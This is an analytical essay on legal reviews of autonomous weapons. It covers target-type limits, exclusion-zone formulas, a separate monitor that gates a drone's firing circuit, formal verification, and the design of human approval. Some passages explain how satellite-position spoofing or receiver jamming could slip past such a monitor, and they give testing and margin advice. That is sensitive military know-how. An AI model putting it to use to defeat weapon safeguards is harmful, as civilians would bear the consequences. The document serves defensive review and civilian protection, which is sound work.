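An object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples of objects that qualify by location, purpose or use include a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, and a hotel that temporarily houses troops. To attack any of these lawfully, the commander has to know what the enemy is doing or intends to do. Engineers can hardly write a target profile that distinguishes a hotel with soldiers in it from any other hotel, and the soldiers may leave between the weapon's activation and the strike.

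An air-defence vehicle is built for war and contributes to military action for almost as long as the enemy has it. If the reviewer limits the weapon to attacking such vehicles, nobody has to work out what each vehicle is being used for. The remaining problem is mostly whether the weapon can recognise them, which trials can measure.

Purpose-built military targets are also usually easier to recognize than civilian objects put to military use. The ICRC points out that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed for the signature of a particular military submarine. But a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

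The restriction leaves some questions about the target open. Destroying the target must still offer a definite military advantage at the time, which destroying a tank in a museum would not. The crew of a working tank may also be trying to surrender. But these cases are much rarer than changes in the use of a truck. A commander can also plan for some of them, for example by marking the museum on the map.

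If the weapon may attack only purpose-built launchers, it would still have plenty of targets against an army with hundreds of them, but it might have almost none against a group that fires rockets from pickup trucks.

Limiting the weapon to military objects also rules out attacks aimed directly at people, whose legal status can change within seconds. The ICRC describes one soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and another about to shoulder one and fire. Their movements could look alike to a sensor. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limiting a weapon's settings and surroundings could be enough if it targets people.

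A limit on target type does not protect civilians near the target. Suppose an air-defence vehicle is parked beside a block of flats. The weapon identifies the vehicle correctly, attacks it, and kills several families. The attack complies with the rule of distinction but may still be disproportionate, depending on where the vehicle is and who is at home. A limit on target type controls neither, so on land the reviewer will nearly always have to add a limit on place or time.

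### How armed forces confine existing weapons

Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun, is a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. According to the U.S. Navy, it is the only close-in weapon in service that can by itself search for, evaluate, track and engage a threat, then check whether it is destroyed. But it stays on the ship and has a short range, and the crew activates it, monitors it and can override it. Few civilian objects fly at a warship the way a missile does. These limits have not prevented every mistake, though. According to National Security Journal, a Phalanx once opened fire on a friendly American jet.

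When the US military moved the gun ashore to shoot down mortar rounds, it had to change the ammunition. A round that misses at sea usually falls into the water, but on land it may fall on a house, even if the weapon has chosen the right target. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, reports that the land version fires explosive rounds that self-destruct, instead of solid tungsten ones, to reduce the risk to civilians and friendly troops.

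The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches a wide area for enemy radars and destroys them. In 2014 it was the only weapon of its kind in use, according to the American think tank CNAS (2014). Jensen quotes a description of a newer version, the Harpy NG, which stays over an area chosen by a human for up to nine hours and strikes radars that match set parameters. It therefore attacks only a narrow type of target, but in nine hours civilians could move close to a radar that had none nearby at launch.

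In a position paper first published in October 2025, the ICRC warns that such constraints are loosening. It reports a spread to new kinds of targets and places, and military interest in swarms and in offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. Phalanx's range of targets has also widened, as the Navy's current version has an added camera system that helps it counter small fast boats, helicopters and drones, all of which civilians also use.

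The evidence is stronger for what weapons can do than for how armed forces have used them. An article published by the ICRC (2023) quotes the head of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade loitering munition, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". It also warns that much public information comes from manufacturers with products to sell. The best-known report of autonomous attacks concerns the Kargu, a Turkish drone, in Libya. According to CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, a UN panel had no evidence to corroborate the claim that the drone was in autonomous mode, and the manufacturer says that a human operator must order each attack. The CEPA article also finds that more and more weapons recognise targets with onboard software, so limits that poor technology once imposed will increasingly have to come from orders.

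### Turning "avoid populated areas" into a limit that people can check

If a reviewer approves a weapon only for its intended use, someone has to tell the troops what that use is. Article 36 asked the 2015 meeting what guidance a review should give them. "Avoid populated areas" is poor guidance because two officers could disagree about whether farmland with six houses on it is populated, and an auditor could not show that either was wrong.

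A checkable limit replaces the adjective with something that people can observe, and specifies how recent the observation must be. Suppose that the commander wants to use the weapon in an area with no civilians. Someone just outside the area could walk or drive in before the weapon stops operating, so there must also be an empty belt around it. The belt's width *d* has to be at least

$$d = vT + r$$

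where *v* is how fast a civilian can travel, *T* is the longest time between the last look at the area and the end of the weapon's operation, and *r* is how far the weapon's effects reach. If the commander checks the area 10 minutes before a 20-minute operation, *T* is 30 minutes. If an observer watches throughout and the commander can switch the weapon off within two minutes of a sighting, *T* is only two minutes. With effects that reach 200 metres, the belt has to be this wide:

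| Roads into the area | One look, 10 minutes before activation | Continuous watch |
|---|---|---|
| Open, with cars at 60 km/h | 30.2 km | 2.2 km |
| Closed, with people walking at 5 km/h | 2.7 km | 0.4 km |

A belt of 30 kilometres is hopeless in most countries. Closing the roads and watching continuously reduces it to 400 metres, at the cost of roadblocks and a drone. For a weapon that attacks air-defence vehicles, the reviewer could then replace "avoid populated areas" with this:

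1. Use the weapon only inside an area marked on the mission map, no larger than 3 by 3 kilometres, for no more than 20 minutes.
2. Close every road into the area and into a belt 400 metres wide around it.
3. Activate the weapon only if live video shows no civilians and no standing buildings in the area or the belt.
4. Activate it only in daylight, with visibility no worse than in the trials.
5. Keep watching. If a civilian appears or the video fails, switch the weapon off within two minutes.
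6. Store the map, the video, the times and the name of the commander who gave the order.

The third condition mentions buildings because video cannot show who is inside them. The sixth condition lets an auditor compare what happened with what the order allowed.

Precise limits are harder to follow, because tired people have to remember and apply them. The drone that works from 300 metres in clear air but only from 30 metres in smoke could have a separate limit for each condition, but this would be useless if the crew could not tell how thick the smoke was. A limit of 30 metres in all conditions would be much easier to obey, but would give up most of the drone's useful range in clear air.

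### Verifying the limit before approval

The weapon must meet the required standard in every combination of conditions that the limit allows, so the reviewer should compare the limit with the table of test results. Trials at the edges of the limit matter most. If the order permits use in visibility as low as 5 kilometres, tests in visibility of 20 kilometres do not show that the weapon meets the standard at 5. Commanders will also use the weapon at the edges more often than the reviewer expects, so it is sensible to set the limit slightly inside the range of conditions in which the weapon passed.

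Next, the reviewer needs proof that users can tell whether the conditions hold. Boulanin and colleagues ask whether users can observe the surroundings during the operation as well as before it, and whether they might lose the communication link. Testers can measure part of this by showing crews video of areas with a known number of civilians. The footage should include people under trees and in parked cars, since those are the people crews will miss.

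Suppose that there is a civilian vehicle in 20 per cent of the areas that crews consider, that they overlook it 10 per cent of the time, and that the weapon misidentifies 5 per cent of civilian vehicles. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false engagement in any one area is

$$0.20 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.001$$

or one in 1,000. But the errors may not be independent. Smoke that hides a vehicle from the crew may also confuse the weapon. If the weapon misidentifies half the vehicles that the crew overlooks, the chance rises to one in 100. The reviewer should therefore test the crew and the weapon together in the same bad conditions, and should be wary of multiplying two figures from separate tests.

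Exercises show whether people keep to the limit when they are busy. The organisers can send actors into the area after activation, cut the video, or supply an old picture with a new date, then count how often the unit activates the weapon or leaves it on when it should not. Even 59 independent exercises without a breach would show with 95 per cent confidence only that units keep to the limit at least 95 per cent of the time. Few armed forces will run that many for one weapon, so the reviewer will often have weaker evidence about the users than about the weapon.

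The reviewer should also read the draft orders, training courses and planning checklists to check whether they state the limit in the same words. Boulanin and colleagues cite John Hawley, a US Army specialist in how people work with machines, who says training should teach operators how the weapon behaves in its intended surroundings, when not to trust it, and how to handle unusual cases. Operators also have to keep practising, because the skills fade.

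Mission planners should then try to plan several realistic missions under the limit. If each mission needs a surveillance drone for its whole duration and the brigade has two drones for twelve launch teams, the limit is unrealistic, because teams without a drone will either not use the weapon or use it without watching the area.

### How use limits fail

Landmines have been subject to use limits for longer than any other weapon that its target sets off. The 1996 rules on mines, which the ICRC sets out, include fencing and monitoring minefields and limiting how long mines stay active. Boulanin and colleagues judge that fences and warning signs ultimately failed to reduce the danger to civilians, and in 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines altogether. Mines are an imperfect comparison for a weapon that operates for 20 minutes, since they can remain dangerous long after anyone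 has stopped maintaining the fence. But an exclusion zone around a newer weapon also protects civilians only while someone maintains it.

Civilians move for reasons beyond planners' control, such as shelling in the next village. Information about targets goes out of date, for example when troops leave a house that sheltered them. The ICRC expects commanders to allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes before activation, and says that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. If a commander has met every condition on the list but then hears on the radio that refugees are heading for the area, the commander should keep the weapon off, because the list sets a minimum and does not replace judgement.

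An intelligent enemy will learn the limit. If the weapon never operates near houses, the enemy will put launchers there. The limit will then protect the launchers as well as the civilians, and a commander who sees the launchers fire will want it changed. The law forbids using civilians as shields, but the attacker must still count those civilians when weighing the expected harm.

The pressure to loosen these limits can be reasonable. In 1987 two missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. According to Military Machine, a website about military equipment, the ship's Phalanx was working but the crew had not activated it. A captain who remembers the Stark has good reason to switch such a weapon on early and leave it on. On land, a commander may extend a 20-minute limit to 30 minutes because a launcher is about to come out of hiding, and if nothing goes wrong, 30 minutes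 may become the habit. A weapon can measure time and position, so engineers can build in those two limits and prevent the commander from changing them. It is much harder to build in a limit that depends on whether anyone is at home.

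## Building the limits into the weapon's software and hardware

A timer that disconnects the firing circuit after 20 minutes would stop a commander from extending the limit to 30. Nobody has to remember or obey the limit once it is built in. But the timer needs a working clock, and engineers have to decide in advance what the weapon does if the clock fails.

Boulanin and colleagues report that some existing autonomous weapons deactivate themselves, cancel the mission or self-destruct in situations that their programming does not allow. A 2023 US Department of Defense directive requires designers to make autonomous weapons complete their attacks within a set time and area.

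### Inputs and safe actions

A weapon can lose an input when a battery dies or an enemy jams a signal, so the reviewer should find out which input each limit depends on and what the weapon does without it.

| Built-in limit | Input it depends on | Safe action if the input is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of target profiles | An undamaged copy of the approved list, and the type of object that the recognition software reports | No attack |
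| Geographic boundary | The positions of the weapon and the target | No attack, then leave the area |
| No-strike map | A current map and the target's position | No attack |
| Time limit with self-deactivation | A clock | Treat the time as expired and deactivate |
| Cap on attacks | A count that survives a power failure | Treat the cap as reached |
| Minimum confidence | The recognition software's score | No attack |
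| Abort when sensors degrade | A measure of visibility, and sensor self-tests | Apply the limit for the worst visibility, or do not attack |
| Abort when a protected object is detected | A working camera, and software that recognises such objects | No attack |

A drone that is blocked from attacking still has to come down somewhere with its warhead. Boulanin and colleagues mention stopping, self-destruction and return to a specific area as options. But a drone that has lost its position cannot reliably find its way back, and if it self-destructs at once, it may explode over a village. One answer is to add a second navigation system that is too imprecise for an attack but accurate enough to reach a large empty area. For a ship's defensive gun, holding fire may be more dangerous than firing, so a reviewer could accept a different fallback, such as sounding an alarm and handing control to the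 crew.

A weapon can keep operating under a stricter limit when an input is missing. The drone whose range falls from 300 metres to 30 in smoke could carry a sensor that measures how thick the smoke is, and the software would set the range limit to match. If the sensor failed, the software would apply the 30-metre limit. The drone would lose most of its range but stay within the conditions in which it passed its trials.

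Engineers can use physical means to make some time limits fail safely. A mine can depend on a battery, so that it cannot explode on contact once the battery runs flat. The 1996 rules on mines combine this kind of self-deactivation with self-destruction. No more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If the full 10 per cent fail to self-destruct, the battery has to disable 99 out of every 100 of the remaining mines.

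The list of target profiles has to stay the same throughout an attack. *Target Profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Article 36, argues that a commander cannot make a reasonable legal judgement in advance about profiles that the weapon develops or refines after activation. Engineers can prevent such changes by storing the list in memory that the weapon cannot rewrite. Testers also need to find out what the profiles match besides the intended targets. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that detects the heat of vehicle engines in general. If testers try it only on armoured vehicles, they may tell the commander that it attacks only armoured vehicles, although a bus would also set it off.

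A cap on attacks is simple to enforce on one drone but awkward to enforce across a group. Suppose a commander launches fifty loitering munitions and wants at most ten strikes. Keeping a shared count requires a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Engineers could instead issue ten electronic permits and block any munition without one from attacking. If the link fails, munitions that already have permits can still attack, but the total cannot exceed ten.

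### A small monitor that can block a complex system

The classifier, the software that recognises targets, may be a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training it on examples. Limits trained into this network would be as hard to check as the rest of it. It is better to put them in a separate program, a monitor, which can block the classifier's output but cannot start an attack.

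For example, a drone might carry four small missiles and search for air-defence vehicles. It may attack only inside an area of 3 by 3 kilometres and for no more than 20 minutes, as in the order that replaced "avoid populated areas". The commander also limits it to two attacks. The monitor runs on its own processor, with its own clock and position receiver, and controls a switch in the only circuit that can fire a missile. The switch is open unless the monitor closes it, and no missile can fire while it is open.

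1. Before launch, the commander loads the map, the time limit and the cap. The monitor rejects any value outside the range that the review approved.
2. During the flight, the classifier nominates an object and sends the monitor its type, position and score.
3. The monitor makes eight checks: the type is on the approved list, the position is inside the boundary, the position is not on the no-strike map, time remains, the cap leaves room for another attack, the score reaches the minimum, the sensors are working, and the camera software has reported no protected object nearby.
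4. If all eight checks pass, the monitor adds one to the count of attacks and closes the switch for half a second.
5. If any check fails or lacks an input, the switch stays open.

The monitor adds to the count before the missile launches, so that a power failure between the two steps uses up a permitted attack instead of allowing an extra one. It also has to allow for the missile's flight time. If the flight can take up to 30 seconds, the last launch must come no later than 19 minutes and 30 seconds after activation.

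The boundary needs a margin as well. If the target's estimated position can be wrong by a distance *e*, the monitor has to use a boundary that lies *e* inside the real one. For a square with sides of length *L*, the share of the area that remains usable is

$$\left(1 - \frac{2e}{L}\right)^2$$

With an error of 50 metres and sides of 3 kilometres, this is about 93 per cent.

The boundary restricts only where the drone may attack, so the drone can fly 40 kilometres to the area with the switch open the whole way.

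### Why the monitor is easier to verify than the classifier

Eight checks that each pass or fail have 256 possible combinations of results. Only one of these allows an attack, and testers can try them all in an afternoon. For the checks that compare numbers, they would also test values just below, at and just above the limit. The logic of such a monitor might take a few hundred lines of code, which two engineers can read line by line.

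The classifier's input is an image. Even an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so testers can only sample them. Testing every version would still not be enough, because engineers have no complete specification to check the classifier against, only examples. They can define exactly when a position is inside a square, but nobody can define exactly which patterns of pixels show a tank, which is why they needed to train a network.

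### What the monitor cannot measure

The monitor can enforce limits only on what its inputs measure. Its clock, counter and receiver measure time, attacks and the drone's own position fairly directly, but the type of object and the score come only from the classifier. The monitor therefore cannot check that an object is an air-defence vehicle, only that the classifier has labelled it as one. If the classifier gives a school bus that label with a very high score, and the bus passes the other checks, the monitor will allow the attack.

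The condition "no civilians present" is harder still to check, because no instrument measures it. Software has to infer it from shapes and movements in an image, and a yard that looks empty may have a family in the cellar. A detector for people would add a second learned system to the monitor, and that system would need its own trials and table of conditions. So even with a monitor, the commander has to follow the order to watch the area.

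Boulanin and colleagues suggest giving the weapon a no-strike list of places such as schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be. The weapon can then avoid a hospital by using its coordinates, without having to recognise it. This works for mapped buildings, but not for a clinic that recently opened in a tent.

A map cannot protect ambulances, because they move. A common proposal is to have the weapon abort when it detects one, but the advocacy group Article 36 objects to this on several grounds. The law presumes that objects in general are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, whereas a detector protects only those that match its profile, so civilians would have to make themselves recognisable. Many types of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible. Article 36 also fears that the red cross and red crescent could be misused if it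 becomes known that they stop certain weapons. An enemy could, for instance, paint them on launchers.

The most serious objection for a reviewer is that commanders may use the weapon in more places because it can abort an attack. Suppose the detector recognises 80 per cent of the ambulances the weapon would otherwise attack. If nothing else changes, the weapon hits a fifth as many as before. But if commanders rely on the detector and use the weapon where there are six times as many ambulances, it will hit 20 per cent more than it did without the detector.

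Article 36 suggests that, when estimating civilian harm, users should not assume that such functions will work. That seems right, because a commander who plans as if a detector were absent has no reason to use the weapon more widely. Leaving out a working detector, though, would be hard to reconcile with the duty to take feasible precautions. Article 36 is less concerned about a ship's missile-defence system that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, since the surroundings are more controlled and there are few ways for a protected object to appear.

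### Verification from the requirement to the retest

The US directive that Scharre (2023) annotates requires systems to go through "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" as well as realistic testing. Verifying and testing a built-in limit can follow the progression that Sanders and Copeland describe, from code review to simulation to physical trials, with one step added before it and several after.

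Building in a limit starts with a requirement specific enough for a test to show that the weapon has violated it. "The weapon must stay in its area" is too vague. A testable version is "The switch must stay open if the target's estimated position is outside the boundary or less than 50 metres inside it, or if the monitor has received no valid position in the past two seconds." The lawyer and the engineer should agree on this wording before anyone writes code.

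Code reviewers then look for any way to bypass the switch and fire a missile. They also check the default values. For example, a program might set latitude and longitude to zero until the receiver starts. That point is in the Gulf of Guinea, so the monitor would place the target outside the permitted area and block the attack. But if the software measures positions from the centre of the mission map, zero is in the middle of the permitted area, and the monitor would not block the attack.

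Simulation comes next because a computer can run a million missions overnight, with random boundaries and routes. A second program, written by different engineers from the same requirement, calculates what the monitor should have done in each mission. If the monitor did something different, at least one of the two programs is wrong.

The hardware can fail even when the code is correct. For example, the contacts of a mechanical switch can weld together, which leaves the circuit closed whatever the monitor does. Testers therefore connect simulated sensors to the real processor and switch, replace the missile with a lamp, and repeat many of the missions in heat, cold and vibration. The lamp should never light when the requirement forbids an attack. They then test the complete weapon in flight.

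Testers next cause faults deliberately. They unplug the position receiver, freeze the clock, cut the power just after the count changes, and replay an old image with a new time stamp. Each time, they check whether the weapon takes the safe action listed in the table, and how quickly.

Testers should run separate trials with false position signals. Signals from navigation satellites are weak, so an enemy can transmit stronger imitations that shift the weapon's calculated position. A monitor that only compares each position with the previous one can easily detect a sudden jump of 5 kilometres, but it may miss a shift of one metre per second, which adds up to an error of 1.2 kilometres after 20 minutes. The monitor can also check positions against motion sensors inside the weapon, although their errors grow with time too. Testers should measure the largest error they can introduce without detection,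 and engineers should set the boundary's margin to match. If that error is 300 metres instead of 50, the usable part of the square falls from 93 per cent to 64 per cent.

After every change, the testers repeat the whole series of tests. A new camera or map format can break a limit even if nobody has changed the monitor, for example if the new maps give distances in feet. Most of the simulated missions can run automatically, so repeating them takes little effort. The state also has to decide whether the change needs a new legal review.

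### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Even a million simulated missions test only some of the situations the software could face. In formal verification, engineers describe a program and its required behaviour mathematically and prove that the program always behaves that way. Software called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof. For the drone, engineers could prove that the monitor never sends the command to close the switch unless all eight checks have passed, regardless of which inputs arrive or in what order.

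Proving that software meets its specification used to take too much work for most software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a machine-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification says. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

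Anthropic, an AI company, and its partner Theorem have since used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, which are places where a test program feeds data into a library. They show that, on a modelled processor and operating system, the program will exit normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash or a memory error.

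These proofs concern compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof of the same kind for a complete running program on x86, a widely used type of processor. Leip points out that such proofs hold even if the compiler, the software that translates a programmer's text into instructions, has bugs.

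AI suits this work because a mistake in an attempted proof does little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says that Claude wrote a billion lines in the proof language Rocq for the Anthropic project. Nobody could read all of that, but people only need to read the theorem and its assumptions.

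Verifying a monitor of a few hundred lines is a far smaller job than verifying 123 libraries, so a state buying an autonomous weapon can now reasonably ask the manufacturer for a proof. The comparison slightly understates the work, because the monitor needs a theorem written specially for it, while "does not crash" means much the same for every program.

According to Tolmach and Klaus, a checked proof does not establish that the mathematical model matches the real program or that the specification matches what people want. They describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a model of the code that keeps copies of a database called Etcd in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original research paper on the method, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Such descriptions from leading AI models scored near 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46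 per cent for agreement with the code. Proving properties of the compiled code directly avoids much of this problem, but the proof still relies on a model of the processor.

For the second question, Tolmach and Klaus borrow an example from algebra. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. Researchers asked an AI system to translate a false version of this statement, with 51 in place of 45, into formal language. The system translated *x* as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

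A theorem about a weapon can also be true without guaranteeing the intended limit. For example, "If a valid position puts the target outside the area, the switch stays open" does not cover the case where the monitor has no valid position. A monitor that allows an attack in that case would still satisfy the theorem, and the enemy could remove the geographic limit just by jamming the receiver. The lawyer should read the theorem in plain words and try to think of an unlawful attack that it would permit, but does not need to follow the proof.

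Even a good proof covers only the command that the monitor sends to the switch. It assumes that the positions are accurate, the clock is right and the switch's contacts have not welded together, so it can replace many of the tests of the monitor's logic but none of the tests of its sensors or hardware. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

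### A mine that meets its specification

The same gap between specification and purpose can appear in a weapon with no software. An anti-vehicle mine explodes when something presses on it hard enough. Article 36 uses 150 kilograms as an illustrative threshold for such a mine, compared with 10 kilograms for an anti-personnel mine. The higher figure is meant to let people step on the mine without setting it off.

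Suppose that a mine's specification says "explode only under a load of more than 150 kilograms", and that tests show that the mechanism does exactly this. Hardly anyone weighs that much, but a running foot strikes the ground with much more than the body's weight. If one running child exerts a peak load of 146 kilograms and a slightly heavier child exerts 167, only the heavier child sets off the mine, and the mechanism has met its specification in both cases.

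Manufacturing tolerances make this worse. If the mechanism is accurate to within 5 per cent, some mines will explode at 142.5 kilograms, and the lighter child will set those off too. Engineers would have to raise the nominal threshold to about 176 kilograms to allow for both the heavier child and the tolerance, and higher still to allow for even heavier children and adults who run. Each increase protects more people but also lets more light vehicles pass. No threshold will protect bus passengers, because a bus can weigh as much as an army truck.

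Testing whether the mine's mechanism meets its 150-kilogram specification cannot show that the figure itself is wrong. Someone has to think of running children and measure the load they put on the mine. The reviewer should therefore ask for trials of whether the limit achieves its purpose, as well as whether the weapon meets the specification. For the mine, testers would apply the loads of people who walk, run, jump and carry things. For the drone, they could replace the missiles with a lamp that lights whenever the drone would have fired, have volunteers drive buses, tractors and ambulances around the area, and count how often the lamp lights.

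### Who may unlock a limit

Someone must be able to change the settings between missions, if only because the location will change. Article 36 accepts that a weapon's target profiles may change between uses, provided they are approved for that weapon and the commander understands them. The same condition would suit the other limits. For example, the review could approve any area up to 3 by 3 kilometres and any time up to 20 minutes, and the commander would choose values within those limits before launch.

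Going outside the range should be much harder. If the officer who wants to fire can unlock the limit from a menu, it is little more than a limit on use. A state could let only a general unlock it, since a general is under less pressure at that moment, but a classifier that failed its trials in smoke will still fail in smoke. Limits that make up for a known weakness in the weapon should stay locked until new trials justify a change, and the authority that approved the weapon should decide when that is.

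The case for letting a senior commander unlock a limit is stronger when the limit depends on the situation. Suppose a launcher 100 metres outside the boundary is firing on friendly troops. A commander with live video of that ground may know as much about it as about the approved area. The state could let two officers together unlock the boundary for that mission and require them to record why. Or it could keep the boundary locked and have a person choose the launcher as the target and aim the missile, so that the attack doesn't rely on the weapon to select the target.

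Any operator should be able to make the weapon safer without special permission, by shrinking the area it operates in, shortening the time it runs or switching it off. A ship's captain under missile attack cannot wait for a ministry to authorize new settings, so the initial review of a defensive weapon has to approve a range of settings wide enough for emergencies.

Engineers can enforce these rules with digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The monitor would reject any setting outside the approved range that lacked a valid signature. But anyone who steals the key can remove the limits, and if the manufacturer keeps a copy for maintenance, the state has to protect that copy too. The reviewer should find out how many keys exist and who holds them, and have testers try expired and forged signatures. Each unlocking should also expire at the end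 of the mission, because otherwise the next crew may launch the weapon without realising the limit is off.

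## Requiring a human decision before the weapon attacks

Required human input suits decisions that the weapon makes badly and that a person can make well with the information and time available. For example, a person with a good view of a building can sometimes tell whether anyone is inside, which no timer or map can establish. If neither the weapon nor a person can make the decision well, requiring approval only delays the attack and makes the person who approved it someone to blame.

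### Approving each attack, stopping an attack and approving the launch

A manufacturer could truthfully say that a human controls the weapon under any of these arrangements:

| What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing | When it closes a decision gap |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack | The weapon does not attack | When the person can make the decision from the available information in the available time |
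| Can stop an attack | The weapon attacks | Only when the person can be relied on to notice a mistake while there is still time to stop it |
| Approves only the launch | The weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile | Only when the facts that the person checked at launch will still hold at the strike |

The middle column matters most, because operators get distracted, fall behind or lose the video. Suppose an operator fails to respond to one nomination in five. If the weapon needs approval to attack, it misses some targets. If the operator can only stop an attack, one false nomination in five becomes a false engagement, in addition to any that the operator looks at and misjudges.

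Stopping an attack is also a race. The operator will lose it unless

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{link}} < t_{\text{warning}}$$

where the left side adds up the time to notice the nomination, judge it and send the command, and the right side is the warning that the weapon gives before it is too late to stop. If the weapon gives 15 seconds' warning and the operator needs 6 seconds to notice, 10 to decide and 1 to send the command, the command arrives two seconds late. A power to stop works better against slow changes, such as refugees walking towards the area. It is a useful backstop for a weapon that already meets the required standard, but a poor way to make up for one that does not.

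Approving the launch can be enough if the target will hardly change before the weapon arrives, as with a bunker that an observer is watching. Approval at launch is a much weaker control if the weapon has to search for its target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 40 km/h, each tank could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres of where it was detected. That is an area of about 560 square kilometres, and the commander who approved the launch knows nothing about the other vehicles in it.

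A weapon that needs human approval for every attack is not autonomous in that mode, because it cannot attack without further human action. US policy calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes wording that describes it as "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The same drone can belong to either category. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must decide whether it attacks.

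The reviewer should therefore assess each mode separately and find out what keeps the weapon in the mode that needs approval. If only an order keeps it there, the requirement is no stronger than a use limit. In the drone with the monitor, engineers could add a ninth check that passes only if the monitor has received a valid signed approval for that particular nomination.

The software still needs to be examined under its new label. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the US directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that recommends targets to commanders, although such software can introduce errors into decisions about whom to kill. A state that reviewed only autonomous weapons could therefore overlook the software whose faults led it to require human approval.

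### Writing down what the person must decide

"A human operator must approve the attack" is as vague as "avoid populated areas". Suppose that the drone with four missiles may now attack army trucks as well as air-defence vehicles, and that it cannot reliably tell whether a truck is in military use. The reviewer could specify the input like this:

| Part of the requirement | Vague version | Version that testers can check |
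|---|---|---|
| Which decision | Approve the attack | Answer two questions separately: whether enemy forces are using this truck now, and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive |
| By whom | A human operator | A targeting officer who has passed the operator trials, has authority to refuse and is not also flying the drone |
| With what information | Relevant data | Live video in which the truck is at least 100 pixels long, the 30 seconds of video before the nomination, and a current no-strike map |
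| In how much time | Promptly | At least 20 seconds of viewing before approval, which lapses after 10 seconds if the drone has not fired |
| If the link fails | Respond safely | No new attack, and every unused approval lapses |

The wording of the question affects what people look for. An officer asked only "Fire?" may assume that the weapon has already established what the truck is, which it cannot do.

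Approval has to expire because the scene changes. A truck moving at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres in 10 seconds but more than 800 metres in a minute, and the longer distance may take it from an open road into a market. If the missile then flies for 30 seconds, the truck will travel about another 400 metres before impact, so the officer also has to judge the road ahead.

The reviewer should limit how many target nominations one officer handles. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) gives an illustration in which people identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system produces 50 a day. Spending ten minutes on each of those 50 would take more than eight hours. An army that assigns the job to one officer who also has other duties has in effect decided that targets will get less than ten minutes each.

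### Whether the operator adds an independent check

Under Backstrom and Henderson's test, human approval makes a difference only if the operator adds an independent check to what the weapon has already done.

Suppose the operator's screen shows only a red triangle on a map, labelled "military truck, 94%". The operator can approve the attack but cannot check the target, because the symbol and the percentage both come from the software whose classification is in doubt. If operators approve every target above 90 per cent, replacing them with an automatic 90 per cent threshold would not change the number of false engagements.

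An operator who sees the video may notice that the truck is carrying hay, or that children are climbing out of it. People also make different mistakes from software. Shaya's neural network learned to recognise vehicles partly from the ground around them, which few people would do, so a person looking at the vehicle itself could catch some of the network's errors.

Raw imagery is not always enough for an operator to check the software's identification of a target. Few people can interpret a radar image, and anyone would struggle to identify a target in a blurred video. A view from another angle, a different kind of sensor or a patrol on the ground would make the check more independent. Asking the operator to identify the target before seeing the software's conclusion would also help, although this takes a few more seconds.

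Engineers make most of these choices long before an operator uses the weapon. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The reviewer therefore has to examine the operator's screen as closely as the recognition software, and to do so before the state buys either one.

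Backstrom and Henderson also describe a design in which the software recommends releasing the weapon only when the area is clear, and the operator decides whether to release it. Software suits this task because boredom does not affect it during long waits. The operator also has to do much less of the weighing that proportionality requires, because the software recommends no attack while it detects civilians nearby. If it mistakes a bush for a civilian, the only result is a delay.

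The dangerous error in this design is a report that an area is clear when someone is there. An operator who has seen a hundred correct reports may stop looking for the person the software missed. The screen should therefore show live video, the edge of the area the software has checked, and any places it could not check, such as the inside of a shed. The state also has to decide whether the operator may attack without the software's recommendation. If this is allowed, the software can only advise against an attack. Otherwise, an attack needs both the software's recommendation and the operator's approval.

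### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

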